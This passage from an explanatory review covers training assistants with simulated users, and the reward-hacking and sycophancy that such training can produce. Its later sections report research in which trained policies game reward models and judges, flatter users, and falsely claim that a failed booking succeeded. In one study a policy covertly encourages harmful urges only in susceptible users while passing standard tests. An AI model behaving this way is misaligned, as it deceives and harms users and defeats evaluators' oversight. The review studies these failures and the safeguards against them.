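Suh and colleagues separated some of these effects on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real conversations. Each request comes with a checklist of about 11 requirements for the response. Three language models not used in the training judged which requirements each response met.

| How the assistant was trained | Requirements met | Win rate against starting model |
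|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.1% | |
| Role-played user | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-played user, real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-played user, real opening message and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned user, real opening message | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Real openings alone account for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between the two simulators in the human study. Personas added little on top of that. The remaining gap is substantial, and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with personas 58.5% of the time. WildBench somewhat favours the fine-tuned simulator because the benchmark's requests come from the same source as the simulator's training data, a problem the human study doesn't have.

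Training with the fine-tuned user helped most with creative writing, where the share of requirements the assistant met was 12.9 points higher than after training with the basic role-played user. For mathematics and coding, the difference was not significant. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on those tasks depends mainly on solving the problem, which practice with a realistic user doesn't teach.

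Making the role-played simulator larger did not clearly help. The assistant met 57.5% of requirements when a newer 14-billion-parameter model played the user with personas, and 59.2% when a 32-billion-parameter model did. With fine-tuned simulators, the figure was 60.7% at 7 billion parameters, 61.5% at 14 billion and 64.8% at 32 billion. Only the increase from 14 to 32 billion brought a clear improvement. A likely reason is that a larger fine-tuned model imitates people more accurately, while a larger assistant model playing the user mostly writes more fluently.

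The researchers also tested each assistant with simulated users it had not trained with. The table shows the training judges' ratings, rescaled to 0–100. The simulator in the last column was trained on a later set of conversations with different ChatGPT models.

| Assistant trained with | Tested with role-played user | Tested with fine-tuned user | Tested with fine-tuned user, later data |
|---|---|---|---|
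| No further training | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Role-played user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-played user, real openings and personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

All the trained assistants did about equally well with the role-played user, so a developer who tested only with that user would have had no reason to prefer one. Differences between the assistants appeared with the fine-tuned users and grew as conversations went on.

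Even so, good ratings with a simulator the assistant wasn't trained with don't guarantee that people will notice an improvement. The assistant trained with the basic role-played user scored 12 points above the starting model when tested with the fine-tuned simulated user, yet participants liked the two assistants equally. The simulator ratings predicted how people ranked the assistants much better than they predicted the size of the gains.

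### Single-turn training on real conversations

Developers can also train without simulated users by giving the model real conversation histories as prompts and training it on one response at a time, as Anthropic did in 2022. Suh and colleagues trained another copy of their assistant this way, with the same judges and algorithm.

This assistant, which had no multi-turn training, met 61.0% of WildBench's requirements. It beat every assistant trained with a role-played user, winning between 57.3% and 63.0% of comparisons, so multi-turn training with an unrealistic user was worse than none. It tied with the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user, at 49.3%.

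WildBench suits single-turn training because both involve writing one response to an existing conversation. In complete simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulated user scored higher than the single-turn assistant with every test simulator, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. That is a small advantage for a much more complicated method. The human study left out the single-turn assistant, so we don't know whether people would prefer the multi-turn version.

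### Why CollabLLM's results look better

CollabLLM also trained with a role-played user, and the 201 people in Wu and colleagues' study seemed to prefer it to the original model. For example, 63.8% found it highly engaging, compared with 42.6% for the original. Suh and colleagues used nearly the same simulator prompt and the same three writing tasks but found no benefit. Several differences could explain this:

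- **Reward.** Suh and colleagues used a single helpfulness rating for the whole conversation instead of CollabLLM's multiturn-aware reward.
- **The user's goal.** Suh and colleagues' simulator had only a short summary of its goal and had to make up the rest. CollabLLM's had a finished article to consult in the document task, so a question from the assistant could draw out new information.
- **Training tasks.** Suh and colleagues trained on every kind of request in WildChat, while one of CollabLLM's three training tasks was close to the writing that people did in the study.
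- **Models.** Suh and colleagues' assistant was less than half the size of CollabLLM's, and the two teams used different models as the user.
- **What people judged.** CollabLLM's participants worked with one assistant throughout and rated the document and the interaction. Suh and colleagues' participants compared two possible next responses, which may favour a finished draft over a clarifying question.

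The results may also conflict less than the headline figures suggest. CollabLLM's lead in average ratings was small, and Suh and colleagues' interval for the role-played user includes a win rate of almost 55%.

Separating the effect of the reward from that of the simulated user requires an experiment that varies both. Neither team trained a model using CollabLLM's reward with a fine-tuned simulated user, so it is not known whether a good enough reward makes up for an unrealistic user, or whether CollabLLM would have improved further with a realistic one.

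### Simulators trained to stay on task

Several teams tried to improve fine-tuned simulators in the autumn of 2026. Gul and colleagues worked on their tendency to wander off or leave early. They fine-tuned a Llama model on users' messages, then trained it with reinforcement learning to produce UserLM-2.0. The reward for a simulated conversation is

$$r = r_{\text{quality}} \times (r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}})$$

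Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its goal word for word, repeats itself or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the task's details that the simulator conveys. Termination rewards the simulator for ending the conversation after it has conveyed all the details and penalises it for ending it earlier.

The naturalness reward comes from a small classifier trained to distinguish simulated users from real ones. When Gul and colleagues trained it only once, the simulator learned within 75 steps to get itself classified as real by writing longer messages over fewer turns. They therefore retrained the classifier every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations.

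A conversation counted as valid if it passed the quality check, ended properly, covered at least 80% of the details and passed as human with at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator, Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned model, and 6.7% for the best prompted model. Of the real conversations, 80.2% were valid.

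This test resembles UserLM-2.0's training reward, which gives UserLM-2.0 an advantage over the other simulators. A detector trained specifically on its messages still recognised most of them. More importantly, Gul and colleagues did not train an assistant with it. Suh and colleagues' simulator conveyed only about 61% of the details in this test, but training with it still produced the assistant that people preferred, so it is unclear how much an assistant would gain from a simulated user that stays on task.

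### Users who leave things out

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, made a cooperative simulated user less informative. After the simulated user wrote a reply, a program gave each sentence a fixed probability of being replaced by the word "inaudible". The user's goal and behaviour stayed the same, so any change in results came from the missing information.

They trained Qwen3.5 models with GRPO on two sets of customer-service tasks. These are the success rates of the 4-billion-parameter model, with a masking probability of 40%:

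| Training user | τ²-bench, full replies | τ²-bench, masked replies | ToolWOZ, full replies | ToolWOZ, masked replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| Masked replies | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Masking lowered success by 8 to 13 points, and training on masked replies did not reduce that drop. This complicates the case for realistic simulators, because making simulated users as difficult as real ones is apparently not enough if the algorithm can't learn from the harder conversations.

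Asking more questions did not help either. Adding a warning to the prompt that replies might be incomplete made the model ask questions five times as often after a masked reply, but success changed by less than 2 points. The model was poor at recognising what was missing, and listed as missing about half of the details it had already received.

Bao and colleagues' remedy, STAGPO, has the policy write a private note before each action, recording what the task requires, what information is missing and how the policy is trying to get it. Training compares turns from different conversations that reached the same situation. For example, if two conversations lack the size of a restaurant party, and the policy asks for it in one but guesses in the other, the outcomes show which worked better.

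On ToolWOZ, the 2-billion-parameter model's success rate was 76.8% with STAGPO and 72.0% with GRPO when replies were masked, and 84.1% and 78.7% when they were full. Three runs of a single configuration had differed by up to 6.1 points, so these gains of about 5 points need to be replicated. STAGPO also started from a model fine-tuned on a few successful dialogues, while GRPO did not. Masking is only a rough model of a reticent person, because the simulated user acts as if it has given the information, while a real person may be unwilling to give it or may not have decided.

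### Simulators that rate and coach the assistant

A simulated user that can predict what a person would write might also predict how satisfied that person is. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained simulators to write a private assessment before each message, including a short thought, whether the assistant followed the instruction, and a rating from 1 to 5. The rating can serve as the reward, so training doesn't need a separate judge.

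WildChat doesn't record what users thought, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred the assessments from the conversations. The researchers checked them against real users' ratings of 909 conversations. Even the best simulators predicted satisfaction only roughly. For 4-billion-parameter simulators, the correlation with users' ratings was 0.38 after this training, compared with 0.24 for a prompted model. At 27 billion parameters, the advantage was small (0.38 against 0.34).

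The team then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with each kind of user and reward, and measured the share of WildBench requirements it met:

| Simulated user | Source of reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 28.8% |
| Role-played | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Role-played | Simulator's own rating | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned | Separate judge | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned with assessments | Separate judge | 41.1% |
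| Fine-tuned with assessments | Simulator's own rating | 41.4% |

Using the simulator's own ratings worked about as well as using a judge and cut the computation by more than half. The table also shows a smaller advantage for the fine-tuned user over the role-played one than Suh and colleagues found. With a judge supplying the reward and real opening messages throughout, the advantage was only 0.8 points, compared with 5.1 points in Suh and colleagues' equivalent comparison, which also used a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant. The later experiment used much smaller simulators and rated every turn instead of the whole conversation, and either change could have reduced the advantage.

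Phan and colleagues' simulator, MIMESIS, also helps explain what the assistant should have done. They trained it on human conversations, including some where people had reported why they sent each message and how they reacted to the response. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it 13 difficult behaviours, such as changing the requirements partway through or not cooperating when asked a clarifying question.

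During the assistant's training, a separate coaching model reads each response along with the simulator's private thought and next message. It writes a short note on how the response could have been better. A copy of the policy then rereads the same response with the note in its context, and each token gets the weight

$$g = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log p(\text{token} \mid \text{history, note}) - \log p(\text{token} \mid \text{history})]\big)$$

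With β = 1, a token that becomes twice as probable when the policy is given the note gets a weight of 0.67, and one that becomes half as probable gets 0.33. Training reinforces tokens in proportion to these weights, in addition to the usual GRPO update. The assistant never receives the notes when it is in use.

Phan and colleagues compared three assistants in eight of UserRL's environments, using nine simulated users that none of the assistants had trained with. The average score was 26.1 after training with GPT-5.5 as the user, 29.5 with MIMESIS, and 31.1 with MIMESIS and coaching. The assistants ranked in the same order with all nine test users, so the gains don't depend on testing with the simulator used in training. But all nine were language models, and no people tested the trained assistants.

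### Learning from real users' next messages

Real users already comment on responses in their next message. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify the messages in WildChat. In 26.5% of them, the user tried again with feedback, such as a correction or a request for more detail. Only 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn, the user tried again with feedback in 83% of messages.

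Reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI) uses this data in two ways. When a user gives feedback, the model rewrites its previous response accordingly, and DPO trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original. When there is no feedback, the model writes 64 responses, and a reward model picks the best and worst using a summary of that user's preferences from earlier conversations.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had OpenAI's o3 compare its responses with ChatGPT's original ones, taking each user's history into account:

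| Training | Win rate against ChatGPT's responses |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewrites made with the user's feedback | 52.0% |
| Reward model without the user's preferences | 47.9% |
| Reward model with the user's preferences | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement did not depend on information about the user. Rewriting without feedback gained 13.8 points, and the feedback added 5.7. In a small study, ten people each judged 50 responses and preferred the two RLHI models to the starting model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. Like InstructGPT's labelers, they were judging replies to other people's requests.

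The feedback is also noisy, because users sometimes contradict themselves or ask for something harmful. The rewrites improved the win rate by 23.4 points with filtering, but by only 2.5 without it. The filter relied on reward models, so the method still needed learned rewards as well as users' comments. Jin and colleagues also replaced ChatGPT's responses with new ones from Llama before training, so a user's complaint might not fit the response the model was rewriting. They had no real conversations about hard mathematics problems, so for those they simulated users who pointed out which step was wrong.

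Recorded follow-ups, like the fixed questions in REFUEL's second experiment, can't show how the user would have reacted to a different response. Suh and colleagues suggest combining real and simulated data by starting each simulation partway through a real conversation and continuing for only a few turns. This would limit how much the simulator's errors build up, but it could also hide the benefit of a question that only helps several turns later.

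## How training can exploit the reward model, the judge or the user

Reward models, LLM judges and simulated users all stand in for people, but they sometimes fail to reflect what people want. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, including those that score well only because of such errors.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as a regime in which increasing the learned reward lowers the true reward. It is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Stiennon and colleagues saw this happen with summaries, but tracking it in detail would have taken a great many human comparisons.

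Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a model in place of people. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, as the true quality of a response, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and then trained policies against the smaller models, mostly without a KL penalty.

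The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. With reinforcement learning, the gold score R followed the curve

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants for a given reward model. On this curve, the gold score is back where it started once d reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak, so a long enough run loses everything it gained. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. A larger policy gained less from training but did not overoptimise more.

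The decline in the gold score means the smaller model's errors must be more than simple random noise. They may, for example, grow larger as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model learned from. If the smaller model's score were the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equal in variance, then on average half of any increase in the smaller model's score would be real. The gold score would rise more slowly than the smaller model's score, but it would not fall.

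The experiment compares one model's scores with another's, and the gold model predicted people's choices imperfectly. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar declines for DPO and related methods with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, and the same curve fit those declines.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, found overoptimisation in a much newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They trained it for 200 steps on clinical counselling, using a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising, but the model's score on MindEval, a test of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end of training, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay". In a second experiment, on creative writing,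 the benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 54.8, and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

MindEval scores again rose and then fell with multi-turn training, even though the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient and the reward model could have penalised it for repeating itself. Correcting the reward model with about 15,000 comparisons that penalised the known exploits didn't help either, because the policy found others, most of them new.

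Policies exploit LLM judges in similar ways. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge wrote very long responses, needlessly reaffirmed details and asked unnecessary clarifying questions. Adding a reward based on length led to other exploits. Methods like CollabLLM, whose judge also rewards asking questions, could encourage unnecessary ones too.

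### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's view even when it is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training can increase it. If raters slightly prefer agreement to correction, the reward model learns to score agreement higher, and reinforcement learning then amplifies that preference.

A small bias in raters' choices can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose the starting policy agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and raters choose agreement over correction in 55% of comparisons. If nothing else about the responses affects their scores, a Bradley–Terry reward model scores agreement 0.2 points higher than correction. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty agrees 76% of the time. With InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02, it agrees almost always, though actual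 training stops short of this optimum.

To see how often reward models have this bias, Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Since corrections scored higher on most questions, optimising against these reward models doesn't have to increase sycophancy overall. However, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its supervised fine-tuned counterpart.

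Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when people rate responses to their own prompts, because someone with a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that agrees with it. InstructGPT's labelers mostly rated responses to other people's prompts, whereas a chatbot's thumbs-up ratings come from the users who wrote the prompts.

Users seem to like agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model rated its responses higher and trusted it more than people who used a non-sycophantic one. Those who used the sycophantic model were also less willing to repair the conflict.

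### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable responses.

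OpenAI's checks before release also relied partly on user approval. Its automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released it anyway. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision and said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

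This account is the best evidence that user ratings can cause problems in a widely used product, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because OpenAI published no comparison with a version trained without the ratings.

### What a longer horizon adds

In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. Multi-turn training seems like a natural remedy, but it also lets a policy earn more reward by changing what the user believes or wants.

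*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes the first theory, so the system loses 100 points, but seeing it makes him enjoy conspiracy theories, and the system gains 100 points for each later one. The gain cancels out the loss after two steps, so over any longer horizon the policy with the highest total always shows Bob conspiracy theories.

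Judging every step by Bob's original preferences would remove this incentive. But if Bob already believed in conspiracy theories, it would reward the system for keeping him that way. CollabLLM's simulated users also have a fixed goal, so an assistant can't earn the task reward by talking them into an easier one. In Car Dealer, by contrast, the reward is the sale price, so a dealer gains by persuading the customer that the car is worth more.

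A longer horizon can also penalise answers that disappoint the user later, but only if the user discovers the problem before the reward is given. Suppose a false reassurance gets a reward of 0.9 if the user never finds out and 0.1 if they do, while an honest answer gets 0.6. A policy trained on the user's immediate reaction will learn to give the false reassurance. If the reward comes at the end of the conversation, honesty gets a higher average reward only if more than 37.5% of users discover the truth by then. Many consequences take longer than a conversation to appear, and a policy can also increase its reward by discouraging users from checking.

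*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that they could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't reflect their own values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among rated conversations, those with at least a moderate risk of any of these harms got more thumbs-up than average. But ratings were lower when there were signs that a user had adopted the assistant's value judgments or acted on its advice. Some users regretted sending messages that the assistant had written. A reward that included this regret would discourage the assistant from writing such messages, but only if users expressed the regret before the reward was calculated.

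### Training on feedback from susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a policy learns when users reward harmful responses. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its responses from 1 to 10. The policy was then trained to imitate the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and avoid the lowest-rated sixteenth.

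| Scenario | Assistant's turns | What the simulated users rewarded | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use or theft | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | 2 | Good news about a booking that had failed | To claim success or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | 2 | A risky action that turned out to be enjoyable | To leave out the risks |
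| Politics | 1 | Agreement with their views | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy scenario, the researchers then made only some users susceptible by giving their profiles character traits such as being easily convinced. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this policy and the original model.

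In another version, susceptible and other users had identical profiles and opening messages, so the policy could distinguish them only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users. Multi-turn training can therefore help a policy learn whom it can exploit. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns and saw no significant increase in harm over one or two turns, but training became unstable, so their experiments don't settle whether a longer horizon makes exploitation worse.

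The safeguards had limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved scores on the standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often reduced harm, but in the booking scenario the policy stopped lying about success and learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge missed much of this subtler behaviour, although its input included the failed booking and its instructions gave hidden errors as an example of deception.

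Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to give bad feedback, and parts of the scenarios are unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always fails, and risky actions always turn out well. The results show what a policy can learn from such feedback, but not how often real users give it.

### Feedback after the consequences are known

In ordinary RLHF, the evaluator has to predict whether advice will turn out well, and the advice itself can distort that prediction. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) delays the feedback until the outcome has been simulated. One language model simulates what the user does and what happens as a result, and another, acting as the evaluator, then judges the interaction with that information.

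The main test simulated a shop. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Three products are available, and only the assistant can see all their features. If the customer buys a product without the feature, the true utility is −1. If they buy nothing, it is 0. If they buy a suitable product, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid.

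When Llama-2-7B was trained with PPO on immediate feedback, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility fell to −0.71, which was worse for customers than buying nothing. A similar run with hindsight feedback had lower satisfaction (0.41) but higher utility (0.18).

The simulated outcomes didn't have to be very accurate. Utility was still 0.12 when Llama-2-7B simulated them itself instead of relying on a 70-billion-parameter model. Liang and colleagues argue that this works because the outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed about the product, so the policy gains nothing by making false claims.

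They also tested two DPO-trained versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, asked about the products and decided whether to buy one. Participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
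| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first ratings would have missed the difference. The result is strong evidence for delayed feedback, but the setting was narrow. The study used ten scenarios with prewritten responses, participants had no needs of their own at stake, and a list of features determined whether a purchase was good.

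Personal advice is harder because its effects may take months to appear and it can change what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant for help eating better. The assistant instead soothes her worries about unhealthy food until she is truly satisfied with eating it, so her later ratings would be high.

*MONA* (2025) proposes nearly the opposite remedy. An overseer rewards each action based on how good its consequences are likely to be, and the policy gets no reward for what actually follows. The policy therefore can't gain from a multi-step plan unless the overseer approves of each step in advance. But this method relies on foresight, which was easy to distort in the RLHS experiments.

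### How well other safeguards work

**KL penalty.** In the experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. At any distance from the starting policy, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. InstructGPT got its best human ratings with a small penalty, which is consistent with their result if the runs without a penalty trained for too long. A penalty is useful when developers can't tell how long to train, but it doesn't correct errors in the reward.

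Average KL divergence is also a poor warning sign of targeted behaviour. If a policy changes its behaviour with only 2% of users, a divergence of 50 in each of those conversations adds 1 to the average.

Combining reward models or judges helps when they make different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that groups of reward models reduced exploitation, but several exploits still worked against the whole group. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), using several evaluators made the reward smoother, but late in training the policy's accuracy on school mathematics still fell while its reward rose. A stronger judge kept out of training may be a better check. The exploits in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* were less effective against Claude Opus 4.5, which was not used in training.

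**Penalties added during training.** In Baldo and colleagues' method, a language model reads a sample of responses every five steps and lists any habits that the reward model seems to favour. A judge then deducts half a point for each listed habit it finds in a response. With these penalties, the counselling policy's MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, still above the best score reached without them. The model that wrote the penalties also judged MindEval, which could have inflated the gain, but a different judge found a similar improvement. The method can only penalise habits that have already appeared.

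Testing with a different simulated user can reveal habits that work only on the one used in training. *LOGIGEN* (2026) found that agents could exploit a simulated user whose replies had little randomness, so their training reward rose while their real ability declined. A more varied simulator prevented this. Good results with unseen simulators are weaker evidence, because an assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with a role-played user did better on such a test but not with people.

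Such tests can also miss targeted behaviour unless the test users include susceptible people who show the cue the policy uses to identify them. In one experiment by Williams and colleagues, the policy learned to encourage harmful urges in users whose favourite colour was red and to behave normally with those who preferred blue.
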